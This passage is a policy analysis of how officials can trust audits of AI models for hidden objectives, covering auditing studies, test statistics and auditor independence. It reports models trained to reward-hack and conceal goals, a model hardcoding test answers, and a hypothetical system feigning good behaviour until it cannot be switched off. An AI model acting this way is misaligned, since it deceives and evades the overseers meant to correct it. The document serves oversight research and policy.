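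The best-known example is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks and colleagues. They trained a model to pursue high scores from the system that grades it instead of doing what its developers want, which is called reward hacking, and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the successful teams had access to the model's parameters and training data, while the team that failed could only send it messages.

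This is good evidence that access helps, but it doesn't show how much interpretability contributed. Training data can reveal an objective without any study of activations. Marks and colleagues also introduced a technique that needs no activations, in which the investigator makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. The model may then reveal what it has learned to hide when it answers as an assistant. The study tested only one objective, and the teams couldn't investigate it again once they knew the answer.

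Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, made the test repeatable by using an AI agent as the investigator. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Some, such as flattering the user, show up in ordinary conversation, while others, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only in certain circumstances. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training the model on conversations that demonstrated it or on documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using two methods, one more effective than the other, which gave 56 models in all.

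The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of every run it submitted ten guesses, and another AI model judged whether any was right. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0 per cent without looking inside the model. With this tool, a separate AI model wrote varied opening passages, and the model under investigation continued them as plain text. When the agent had to write the passages itself, it did no better than with conversation alone.

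Interpretability tools helped less, and only with some models. Among models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, the five interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. They made almost no difference with models that had learned from conversations. Where the training against confession was stronger, they lowered the success rate by nearly 4 percentage points. One tool, which strengthens a direction associated with honesty, led models to admit to faults they didn't have, so the agent wasted time on false leads.

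Sparse autoencoders brought little benefit overall. Since the agent didn't know which behaviour to look for, this counts against the defence that autoencoders are good at discovering unknowns. One exception was a version of the model with planted scepticism about AI regulation. The agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs using conversation, but in 8 of 16 with an autoencoder, because latents related to AI governance led it to ask about the subject. Two tools that used only text did better still, with 15 of 16.

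The agent sometimes had the right evidence and failed to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers that the tests expected. The autoencoder displayed latents related to competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. A skilled human analyst or a better agent might have followed the clue. Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not the most capable model available even at the time. Their results measure what the tools add for this one agent, so an audit firm would need to be tested separately.

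### What access, data and computing power add

Auditors want more access to a model than developers want to give. Goyal and colleagues measured how much an auditor gains from more access, compared with more data or a larger analysis program. They simulated three kinds of audit and varied all three resources in each.

In the first simulation, the auditor estimated how differently a model treated two groups of people on average. More data reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditor's program was reasonably large, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the unfairness lies in the model's answers, and the auditor mainly needs enough of them to estimate the average well.

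Access mattered much more when the developer was cheating. In this simulation, the developer sometimes secretly reported the model's answer to a different question than the auditor had asked. An auditor who saw only the final answers could do no better than guess, however many she saw. She did better when she could also see the numerical score behind each answer, and better still with the activations, particularly those in the layer closest to the input.

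The third task was to detect lies told by four large language models. Access to one hidden layer raised the detection score by 0.13 on average, but each further layer added 0.01 or less. An auditor with one hidden layer and 100 transcripts scored 0.92, while one with no hidden layers and 3,000 transcripts scored 0.90. With one hidden layer and 3,000 transcripts, the score was 0.98. Making the auditor's program 25 times larger helped little.

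Internal evidence was clearly useful here, unlike in most of AuditBench. This is probably because Goyal and colleagues could train their detector on labelled examples of lies, whereas the agent in AuditBench had to work out what kind of fault it was looking for. An official can therefore expect more from an interpretability audit if she asks about a specific kind of fault for which examples exist. She also has less reason to demand every layer of the model for every question.

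An auditor's test score applies only to the level of access the auditor had during the test. The investigators who examined OpenAI's role in the Hugging Face break-in had six days and seven agreed questions, and Goyal and colleagues report that they couldn't query the main model involved. If Alder earned its score with full access to a model, that score would be a poor guide to how well Alder would perform under those conditions.

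### What a score tells a novice

Suppose a tester gives Alder ten models with planted faults, and Alder finds nine. The natural estimate is that Alder detects 90 per cent of such faults, but luck can greatly affect the result of only ten trials. The 95 per cent confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in at least 95 per cent of tests, runs from about 55 to 99.7 per cent. A firm that detects only 55 per cent of faults would still find nine or more out of ten about 2 per cent of the time.

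A result of nine out of ten is compatible with Alder detecting either 55 per cent or 99.7 per cent of faults, and the difference matters a lot to the official. Suppose again that 20 per cent of models have a fault and that Alder raises false alarms on 10 per cent of sound ones. If Alder detects 55 per cent of faults, a model with a clean report has an 11 per cent chance of being faulty. If it detects 99.7 per cent, the chance is less than 0.1 per cent.

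Even a perfect record leaves some doubt. A firm that misses one fault in ten has a 4 per cent chance of getting through 30 trials without a miss. The table shows the highest miss rate at which a perfect record is still at least 5 per cent likely.

| Trials without a miss | Miss rate that remains plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | up to 26% |
| 30 | up to 10% |
| 100 | up to 3% |
| 300 | up to 1% |
| 3,000 | up to 0.1% |

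These figures apply only if the trials are independent. AuditBench includes 896 runs for each set of tools, but only 14 different behaviours. Finding flattery in run after run adds little evidence that an agent can find other faults. The official should ask how many different faults a firm has been tested on, not just how many trials it has completed.

Anyone relying on an auditor also needs to know how often the auditor raises false alarms. An auditor who reports a fault in every model will catch every faulty one. Suppose 20 models in 1,000 have a hidden objective, and an auditor detects 90 per cent of them. If the auditor also wrongly flags 10 per cent of the sound models, there will be 18 correct warnings and 98 false ones, so only about one warning in six will be right. If the auditor has the same detection rate but wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the sound models, about two warnings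 in three will be right.

AuditBench can't measure how often auditors accuse sound models, because every model in it has a planted behaviour. It also doesn't penalise an agent's wrong guesses as long as one of its ten is right. Someone who knew the list of 14 behaviours could therefore name any ten and have a 71 per cent chance of including the right one, without examining the model. Sheshadri and colleagues have published the list, so a firm that takes the test now might have seen it.

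False alarms are also harder to count than misses. A tester knows which faults they planted, but can't be sure an unmodified model has none. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't remove the quirks Llama already had, so some of the agent's wrong guesses may have described real faults that nobody planted. As with unplanned faults under Rahman's contract, a specialist would have to investigate these reports before the tester scored them.

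### Faults that nobody planted

A score on planted faults helps the official only if the auditor would do about as well on natural ones. AuditBench gives some reason for caution, because the results depended heavily on how the faults were planted. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent on the hardest, although both groups contained the same 14 behaviours. The difference came from how the models had learned the behaviours and learned to conceal them. Nobody knows which group is more like a model that has acquired a hidden objective by accident.

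Natural faults could be harder to find than any of these. Sheshadri and colleagues planted their behaviours with a short period of narrow training, and cite work by Minder and colleagues showing that such training changes a small, readable part of the model's internal activity. An objective that developed gradually over months of ordinary training might leave more diffuse traces, but it might also show up in many more situations, giving an auditor more chances to notice it.

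A lie detector can score well on the kind of lie it was trained on and much worse on others. Goyal and colleagues trained detectors on cases where someone had instructed the model to lie, then tested them on lies that arose differently, such as a model denying that it knew the answer to a dangerous question. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for one kind of lie it fell to about the level of guessing. More training data generally made detectors with internal access slightly worse at the new kinds of lies, probably because they learned more about features specific to the old kind. Other detectors might carry over better, but an official who saw only the 0.99 would have greatly overestimated how well these detectors catch other kinds of lies.

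A good score also doesn't show how an auditor would cope with a model or an explanation deliberately built to mislead her tools, unless the test included such cases.

Testers can reduce these problems, though not solve them, by planting faults with several methods, keeping some of the methods secret, and reporting the results for each method separately. If Alder does well on every kind of planted fault, including kinds its analysts have never seen, the official has better reason to expect it to do well on natural faults. If its scores range from 20 to 90 per cent, she should plan for a result near the bottom of the range. Testers could also include natural faults that developers have discovered by other means, though these may have been the easiest to find.

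### Decisions that can be made only once

Known-answer tests are most useful for decisions that officials make repeatedly. A department that approves 50 models a year can tolerate a few mistakes, withdraw those models and learn which auditors to avoid. A minister who gave an AI system permanent control of the national electricity grid could not withdraw it after a mistake. The minister would have to decide in advance whether an audit that found no hidden objective was good enough, even if the system planned better than any engineer.

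No auditor has a track record for this decision, because previous audits concerned other systems, whose faults people could recognise and correct. The acceptable risk is also much lower here. To be confident that the auditor would miss no more than one fault in 1,000, the official would need about 3,000 trials without a miss, all involving faults like the one she fears. But testers can plant only the faults they can think of, and a system that reasons better than they do might have an objective, or a way of hiding it, that none of them would have imagined. Nor can the official wait to see whether the audit was right, because by then it would be too late to act.

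Engineers can open a new kind of bridge without a track record for that design because they have tested the steel and have a reliable theory of how the parts behave together under load. Interpretability researchers don't yet have such a theory of language models. Formal proofs about a model's behaviour would also substitute for a track record, in cases where someone could produce them.

The minister might propose building a record in stages by letting the system run one substation, then a city, then a region. This would expose ordinary incompetence and many kinds of fault. It would be much weaker evidence about a hidden objective, because a system whose objective was lasting control would have good reason to behave well until engineers could no longer switch it off.

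The official could instead refuse to make the grant permanent. If the system's authority expired every year and engineers kept the skills and equipment to run the grid themselves, a missed fault would be less likely to do irreparable damage. She would then make a series of smaller decisions and could use what she learned from each in the next.

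## Who appoints, pays and supervises the auditor

Somebody has to choose the auditor, pay for the work, provide access to the model and decide what the public may read. In AI auditing, the developer has usually controlled most of this. An auditing firm that scores well on secret tests could still keep quiet about a fault in a real model if it needs the developer's goodwill. The official therefore has to ask how the auditor got the job as well as how good it is.

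### Four kinds of independence

People who call an auditor independent may mean any of four things. An auditor is independent in appointment if the company it examines can neither choose nor dismiss it, and in payment if its income doesn't depend on pleasing the company. It is independent in access if it decides what to examine and the company can't withhold what it needs, and in publication if it can share its conclusions without the company's consent.

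Having one of these doesn't guarantee the others. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI brought in investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. CNBC (2026) reported that METR accepted no payment for the work. But OpenAI had picked the investigators, supplied the data and redacted the report. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, the investigators got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last of three visits, after pointing out gaps. They revised the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but said they had otherwise removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also said that their wish not to deter developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and edited the report.

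So even an unpaid investigator can have a reason to go easy on a company. In Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, California State Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan quotes evaluators who work under contract as saying something similar: "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

An auditor that cannot publish its findings independently may not be able to tell the official anything. METR was once in this position with OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes its work on both models as informal pilots under non-disclosure agreements, which gave METR no right to report its findings outside the companies. METR also lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation, and it said it had not audited either model.

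Appointment and payment mainly affect an auditor's honesty, and access affects its coverage. None of the four kinds of independence makes an auditor more competent. In the earlier example, where a competent auditor misses 30 per cent of faults, a model with a clean report has a 7.7 per cent chance of being faulty. If the auditor also hides half of its real findings and half of its false alarms, that chance rises to 14.6 per cent. Making the auditor fully independent would bring the chance back to 7.7 per cent but no lower.

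### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that these arrangements matter comes from pollution audits in India. In Gujarat, many industrial plants had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report the results to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year test, run with the regulator, of another system. The researchers randomly moved about half of 473 plants to the new system, in which a lottery matched auditors to plants and a central pool paid every auditor the same fixed fee. Staff from engineering colleges then measured the same pollutants again at a random sample of the plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to these repeat measurements.

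Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Of every 100 plants, 93 received a clean report, and even if every reported violation was real, 52 of those 93 were over the limit. That is 56 per cent, hardly less than the 59 per cent for all plants, so a clean report gave the regulator almost no information.

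The new rules made auditors 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more truthfully under the new ones. Evidently they could already measure pollution but had no reason under the old rules to report what they measured.

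Duflo and colleagues introduced the lottery, the pool and the repeat measurements together, so their experiment can't show how much each would have achieved alone, or whether pooled fees would be enough by themselves.

The regulator still had to trust some new people, who ran the lottery or repeated the measurements. But they had no client to please, and they were easier to check than the auditors. Anyone can watch a lottery, and a third person could check a disputed repeat measurement by taking the same kind of instrument to the same chimney.

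The official could copy the lottery and the pool for AI auditors without knowing anything about activations. The repeat measurements would be harder to copy, because there is no agreed way to measure whether a model has a hidden objective. If she sent Birch to examine the same model and it disagreed with Alder, she would have two conflicting letters and still not know which to trust. The closest substitute for repeat measurements is to secretly test auditors on models with planted faults.

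### Who pays for a bond rating

In the years before 2008, American banks bundled home loans into securities and paid credit-rating agencies to grade them. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy analyst Scholl argues that the agencies had an incentive to rate them generously. If an agency employee thought a bundle didn't deserve AAA, the safest grade, the bank could take it to a more compliant competitor. The penalty for an inflated rating would come years later, if at all, but an agency that turned business away would lose market share at once.

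The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities the rating agency Moody's rated AAA in 2006 were later downgraded. This doesn't prove that the agencies were biased, because they could have made an honest mistake about house prices, as many investors did.

An older episode separates the effect of payment more clearly. In the early 1970s, Moody's charged the companies that issued bonds, while Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974, when it switched to charging issuers too. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the grades that the two agencies gave to the same bonds before and after the switch. Moody's grades were higher on average before it, and Standard & Poor's grades rose to match them afterwards. The most obvious explanation is the change in who paid Standard & Poor's.

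Readers could see the pattern without trusting another expert, because both agencies published their grades and anyone could compare them without knowing how to value a bond. Defaults are also public, so ratings eventually acquire a track record, although it came too late for the investors of 2008. A hidden objective in an AI system may never produce anything as visible as a default.

A developer that chooses its own auditor can also get a misleading result without anyone being dishonest. Suppose a model has a fault and every available auditor has a 30 per cent chance of missing it. If the developer commissions one audit and must publish the result, the chance of a clean report is 30 per cent. If it privately commissions three audits, from auditors who make their mistakes independently, and publishes only the one it likes best, the chance of getting at least one clean report rises to 66 per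 cent. With five audits, it is 83 per cent.

The official can prevent this without judging any of the audits, by requiring developers to register every audit before it begins. Brundage and colleagues also want standard terms of engagement, so that companies can't shop around for a favourable auditor.

### Inspecting the accountants

In financial auditing, for example, a separate body supervises the auditors. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the United States Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002. Its inspectors visit accounting firms, select some of their audits and check the files against auditing standards. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, but a levy on listed companies pays for the board.

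Several foreign governments refused to let the board's inspectors into their countries, even though local accountants were auditing companies listed in America. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, Lamoreaux (2016) compared these accountants with accountants in countries that admitted the inspectors. Those open to inspection warned more often that a client might go out of business and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings.

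These are indirect measures of quality, and the countries that refused inspection may differ from the others in ways that also affect their accountants. But all three point in the same direction, and the first two measure the kind of mistake that worries the official, which is an auditor keeping quiet about bad news.

Investors had to trust the inspectors as well as the accountants. But an inspector's task is easier to verify than an accountant's, because he doesn't need to value the whole company. He looks in a file for evidence that the accountant did what the standards require, such as confirming a bank balance with the bank, and someone else can check the same file.

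This worked less well when the inspected firm knew which files the inspector would open. In 2019, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the government agency that oversees the board, announced a $50 million penalty against KPMG, one of the largest accounting firms. KPMG staff, some of whom had moved there from the board, had obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect and had revised the paperwork for some of them. A leaked list of planted faults would make tests of AI auditors less reliable in the same way.

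### The arrangements at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly promised the same. Later that month, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement that includes independent evaluation as one of four safety measures. President Trump called it "morally binding". Reuters noted that the accord doesn't specify how to carry out the evaluations.

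Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Faculty would evaluate its models and test their safeguards, and that Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. It acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled system for paying them. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly because it considers the work urgent, but thinks pooled or government funding should replace this arrangement in the long term.

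Anthropic (2025) also announced a joint business group with Accenture, focused on selling Claude to companies, and said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. A critical report from Faculty could therefore hurt a product that the rest of Accenture sells.

On the day Anthropic announced the evaluation work, more than 100 researchers published a letter setting out what they thought independence required. By October, more than 200 had signed it. The signatories wrote that evaluators "should not have other significant commercial business" with the companies they examine, as quoted in AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. They also wrote that the companies should not own or govern the evaluators, or make payment depend on the findings. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* pointed out that Accenture's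 position conflicts with the first condition.

Accenture could probably survive without Anthropic's business. It reports about 9,000 clients and annual revenue of about $70 billion, whereas a small evaluator might close if it lost one contract. But the managers who run Accenture's Claude business still have their own targets to meet. Anthropic's own *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence as a requirement and says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate.

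METR comes closer to meeting the letter's conditions. It is funded by donations, takes no money from AI companies and can't accept gifts from people who work at the leading ones. The rule on employees' gifts used to be looser. Barnes, who founded METR, once wrote that it was open to donations from AI company employees, provided that they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. According to CNBC, METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024.

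The companies still give METR free tokens to use their models, which it spends on research and engineering as well as evaluations. Critics have also questioned its donors' connections. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, points to ties between METR and Anthropic's investors and staff. An official can ask about such ties, but would find it hard to decide how much weight to give them.

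In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three levels of access that Anthropic is developing.

| Level | What the evaluator may see | What it may publish | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
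| First | Material for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves | SecureBio |
| Second | More internal information | Anything, apart from redactions that it can dispute in public | None named |
| Third | Roughly what the company's risk assessment teams see | As at the second level | METR |

Even at the third level, customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models remain off limits. The restriction on architecture would matter more to an interpretability auditor than to most other auditors, because interpreting activations requires some knowledge of how the network's layers fit together.

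Anthropic reached these terms after some hard bargaining. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports. The negotiators also discussed barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. That would protect trade secrets, but an evaluator would have no other company to work at if the first ended the arrangement, and couldn't compare practices between companies.

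UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared its system to the one for large American banks, where regulators station permanent inspectors. The access is similar, but Anthropic invited METR and could withdraw the invitation, while a bank can't choose or dismiss its inspectors because they work for a regulator with legal powers.

METR has nonetheless published things that Anthropic might have preferred to keep quiet. In November, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, METR reported that the company's public risk report understated how much its AI development was speeding up. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) adds that Anthropic's redactions limited the detail METR could give. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, conceded in a statement printed in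 ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up too.

The review began before the embedded programme and was separate from it, but it is useful evidence about METR's honesty, because an auditor who depended on Anthropic's money would have found that sentence harder to write. It is weaker evidence about METR's accuracy, since readers can't see the data behind the conclusion.

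### Disputes at OpenAI

OpenAI's assessors started work under narrower terms in November. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reported that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of an assessor's team and choose which staff the team talks to. Apollo Research may speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its assessors, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Sydney Von Arx told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors also can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

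OpenAI answered that there are no standards for embedded evaluations yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time. Some terms do protect Apollo. In an extract quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo says that OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something that Apollo learned from employees, Apollo may publish the refusal.

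The rules about conversations matter because employees know where the problems are. An assessor with four months can't search everything, and a single remark from an engineer might direct her to the right training run. The list of approved employees also makes it easier to guess who talked. If only ten people are allowed to speak to Apollo and a damaging fact comes out, each of them is an obvious suspect, and that exposure deters complaints.

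This concern grew after OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for, in its words, "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this characterisation and said it was finalising contracts with assessors and remained committed to working with them. CNBC reported both accounts.

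An outsider can't tell from these statements which account is right, and a company needs to protect its secrets. But staff who believe Balesni's account will be more careful about what they tell Apollo, even if that account is wrong. An official who reads that employees raised no concerns should consider that they may have held back. She could ask for a way for staff to contact assessors without the company knowing, and METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews.

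An assessor may also depend on a developer that could buy it. Goodfire, the interpretability firm among the assessors, does work inside OpenAI that Mowshowitz thinks looks much like contract work. According to a press report that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined. If the sale had gone through, Goodfire's analysts would have been examining their own employer's models. A firm that might one day sell itself to a developer also has a reason not to embarrass that developer.

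Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations may achieve little if companies give the findings little weight when deciding what to build. This could happen whatever the assessors' terms. Apollo proposes that each evaluation test specific safety claims made by the developer, which would at least let the official see which claim an assessor had failed to confirm.

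### Licensed auditors

A government could take some of these choices away from the developer. In 2023, Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic described a scheme in which the government sets outcome-based safety standards and licenses private organisations to check whether developers meet them. The nonprofit Fathom has a similar plan for what it calls independent verification organisations. Developers could choose to join in return for partial protection from lawsuits, and would then need certification from a licensed organisation. An organisation whose clients failed to meet the standards could lose its licence. Hadfield and Clark would also let licensed organisations penalise developers, a power that Fathom's plan does not include.

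In September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813, which sets standards for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors. Anthropic had backed both bills in August, and OpenAI endorsed them on the day he signed them. Newsom also asked a group of experts to advise by November on what should count as an adequate audit and whether to require embedded evaluators at the companies with the most powerful systems. In Congress, a Democrat and a Republican introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. The bill, which Fathom helped to draft, would bring verification organisations into federal law.

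Scholl thinks the plan repeats the mistake of the rating agencies, which also had government approval. As long as developers choose among the licensed organisations, each organisation will do the least the government allows and compete on speed and price. Companies that buy AI systems may also be happy with a lax audit, because much of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people. Someone who buys a building, by contrast, wants it to meet the fire code because she might be inside when it burns.

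Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, agrees about the danger but draws the opposite conclusion. He told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators would depend on the large companies for revenue and might "start rubber-stamping stuff". He thinks the threat of losing a licence prevents this.

The threat of losing its licence deters an auditor more if bad audits come to light sooner. Suppose leniency keeps a client worth $2 million a year in profit, but carries a 20 per cent chance that an overlooked fault will surface and cost the auditor a licence worth $50 million. The auditor discounts future money at 8 per cent a year. If the fault would surface only after ten years, leniency brings in $13.4 million in today's money against an expected cost of $4.6 million, so the threat does not deter the auditor. If it would surface after one year, leniency brings in $1.9 million against an expected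 cost of $9.3 million, and the threat works.

Governments also hesitate to use the strongest penalties. Scholl notes that the accountants of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, paid a fine of only $745,000, and that governments have avoided closing large accounting firms because so few would be left. California would face this problem from the start, because there would be even fewer competent AI auditors.

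One remedy is to assign auditors by lottery, as in Gujarat. Scholl objects that this would destroy the competition that Fathom relies on to improve the methods. If a firm gets the same share of the work whatever it does, it has little reason to invent a better test.

The regulator can partly meet this objection by making the firms compete for its approval instead of the developer's. Suppose three firms find 90, 60 and 30 per cent of planted faults in secret tests, with similar rates of false alarms. The lottery could give them half, a third and a sixth of the work. Developers would have no say, and every firm would earn more by finding more faults. Because the results come in within months, a lenient firm would not have ten years to profit from its leniency. However, the firms would get better at finding planted faults, which is useful only if those resemble real ones. A lottery can also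 send a biology specialist to examine a model's hacking skills, so the regulator would need a separate draw for each subject.

Money could come from a levy on developers, as listed companies pay for the accounting board. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists recommends a pool that companies and governments fund together. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors. They want compulsory disclosure of financial relationships and a waiting period for anyone who moves between a developer and an auditor. The KPMG case suggests that people who leave the regulator should face the same waiting period.

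Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they are assessed only because the law demands it, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Brundage and colleagues propose using their four assurance levels to raise the minimum gradually. They recommend the first level, which they regard as the best current practice, for frontier AI in general. The second, which requires more non-public information and an examination of the company as a whole, is their near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art. They don't think the top two levels are feasible yet.

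### Who supervises the licensing body

A body that licenses auditors also needs oversight. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the accounting board. This nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval over its standards. Some of the paper's many contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which this body would supervise. They know the work well, but they would also benefit if governments required more auditing.

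The government department above this body wouldn't need to repeat its work. Much of what it has to check requires no knowledge of interpretability.

| What the department has to check | Does it need a specialist? |
|---|---|
| Whether a lottery chose the auditor | No |
| Who paid, and what other business the auditor has with the developer | No |
| Whether the auditor published on time and listed its redactions | No |
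| Whether a redaction hides something important | Yes, and one with access to the full report |
| Whether the planted faults resemble natural ones | Yes |
| Whether the required methods can find the fault in question | Yes |

The official can handle the first three rows by herself, as can a journalist or legislator. In 2020, for example, several groups asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to reject changes to the accounting board's rules on auditor independence. The Consumer Federation of America (2020) quotes them as arguing that the changes would weaken the rules and that the board had adopted them without any opportunity for public comment. Assessing the first complaint takes some knowledge of accounting, but anyone can find out whether there was a comment period.

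A lottery and a pool therefore let the official check facts such as who chose Alder and who paid it, instead of having to judge whether Alder resisted the temptation to please its client, which she can't do. This does more than pass her trust along to another specialist. In Gujarat, false reports fell by 80 per cent alongside changes of this kind.

The last three rows still need specialists, and the licensing body would have trouble finding any who didn't already know the auditors. METR is among the most prominent organisations in the field and has fewer than 50 full-time staff. A regulator that hired ten experienced people would have to recruit them from the auditors or the developers, and some would expect to go back.

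The people in charge may have the wrong motives even when they have good advice. Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing" and has signalled that he doesn't want to impede the industry's growth. A department that answers to a president with this view might license lenient auditors even if it understood interpretability well. Voters can see who runs the department and can replace the government, as Hurwicz suggested, but they would first need evidence that the department's auditors were missing faults.

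Courts are another check that doesn't depend on the department. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over what he called a loss of control of its systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that he described the Hugging Face break-in as only one of 80 incidents. A judge can examine records of a break-in without reading any activations, but has nothing to examine if a fault has not yet caused an incident. For those faults, the official still depends on a small group of specialists, most of whom learned the same methods from one another.

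## When several auditors share the same errors

Suppose the official has removed the financial conflicts by using a lottery to choose three firms and a public pool to pay them. All three report that the model has no hidden objective. But if they all use the same method, and that method can't detect an objective the model does have, their three honest reports provide little more evidence than one.

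### What a second opinion adds

Goldman's warning against counting opinions rests on a calculation with likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Multiplying the prior odds on the claim by this ratio gives the odds after seeing the evidence.

The competent auditor from the earlier example reports "clean" on 90 per cent of sound models and 30 per cent of faulty ones, so her clean report has a likelihood ratio of 3. If 20 per cent of models have a fault, the odds that a model is sound start at 4 to 1. Her clean report raises them to 12 to 1, which is the 7.7 per cent chance of a fault calculated earlier.

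Now suppose Alder is such an auditor, and another invented firm, Cedar, also reports "clean". The ratio for the two reports together is

3 × (chance that Cedar agrees with Alder if the model is sound) / (chance that Cedar agrees with Alder if it is faulty)

The disciples of Goldman's guru agree with him whether he is right or wrong, so for them the fraction is 1. It is also 1 if Cedar agrees with Alder only 80 per cent of the time, but equally often for sound and faulty models. Goldman calls someone like this a "non-discriminating reflector".

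| How Cedar behaves when Alder reports "clean" | Agrees if sound | Agrees if faulty | Chance of a fault after both reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies Alder | 100% | 100% | 7.7% |
| Usually repeats Alder's mistakes | 95% | 80% | 6.6% |
| Makes its own mistakes | 90% | 30% | 2.7% |

The last row is an example of conditional independence. Once we know whether the model is sound, Alder's verdict doesn't help us predict Cedar's. Goldman requires only some independence of this kind, and describes two ways to get it. Cedar could examine the model without using Alder's work. Or it could read Alder's report, look for objections that Alder hadn't considered, and agree only after answering them. So a firm that has seen another's findings can still add evidence if it was prepared to reject them.

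The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice could assume experts are independent unless she has evidence that they aren't. Goldman disagrees, because people in the same field are very often influenced by the same third party even when they don't influence each other. Goldman's objection seems right for interpretability, where a few papers have shaped most of the methods.

Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, argues that a dependent opinion can add evidence. He contends that Goldman's formal argument relies on an illegitimate assumption and that Goldman's examples are unconvincing, and he gives a qualified defence of siding with the larger number of experts. A follower's opinion should count in at least one kind of case. Suppose the disciples had compared several gurus and chosen the one whose past claims held up best. Their loyalty would then be evidence that he is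 reliable, even though they now repeat everything he says.

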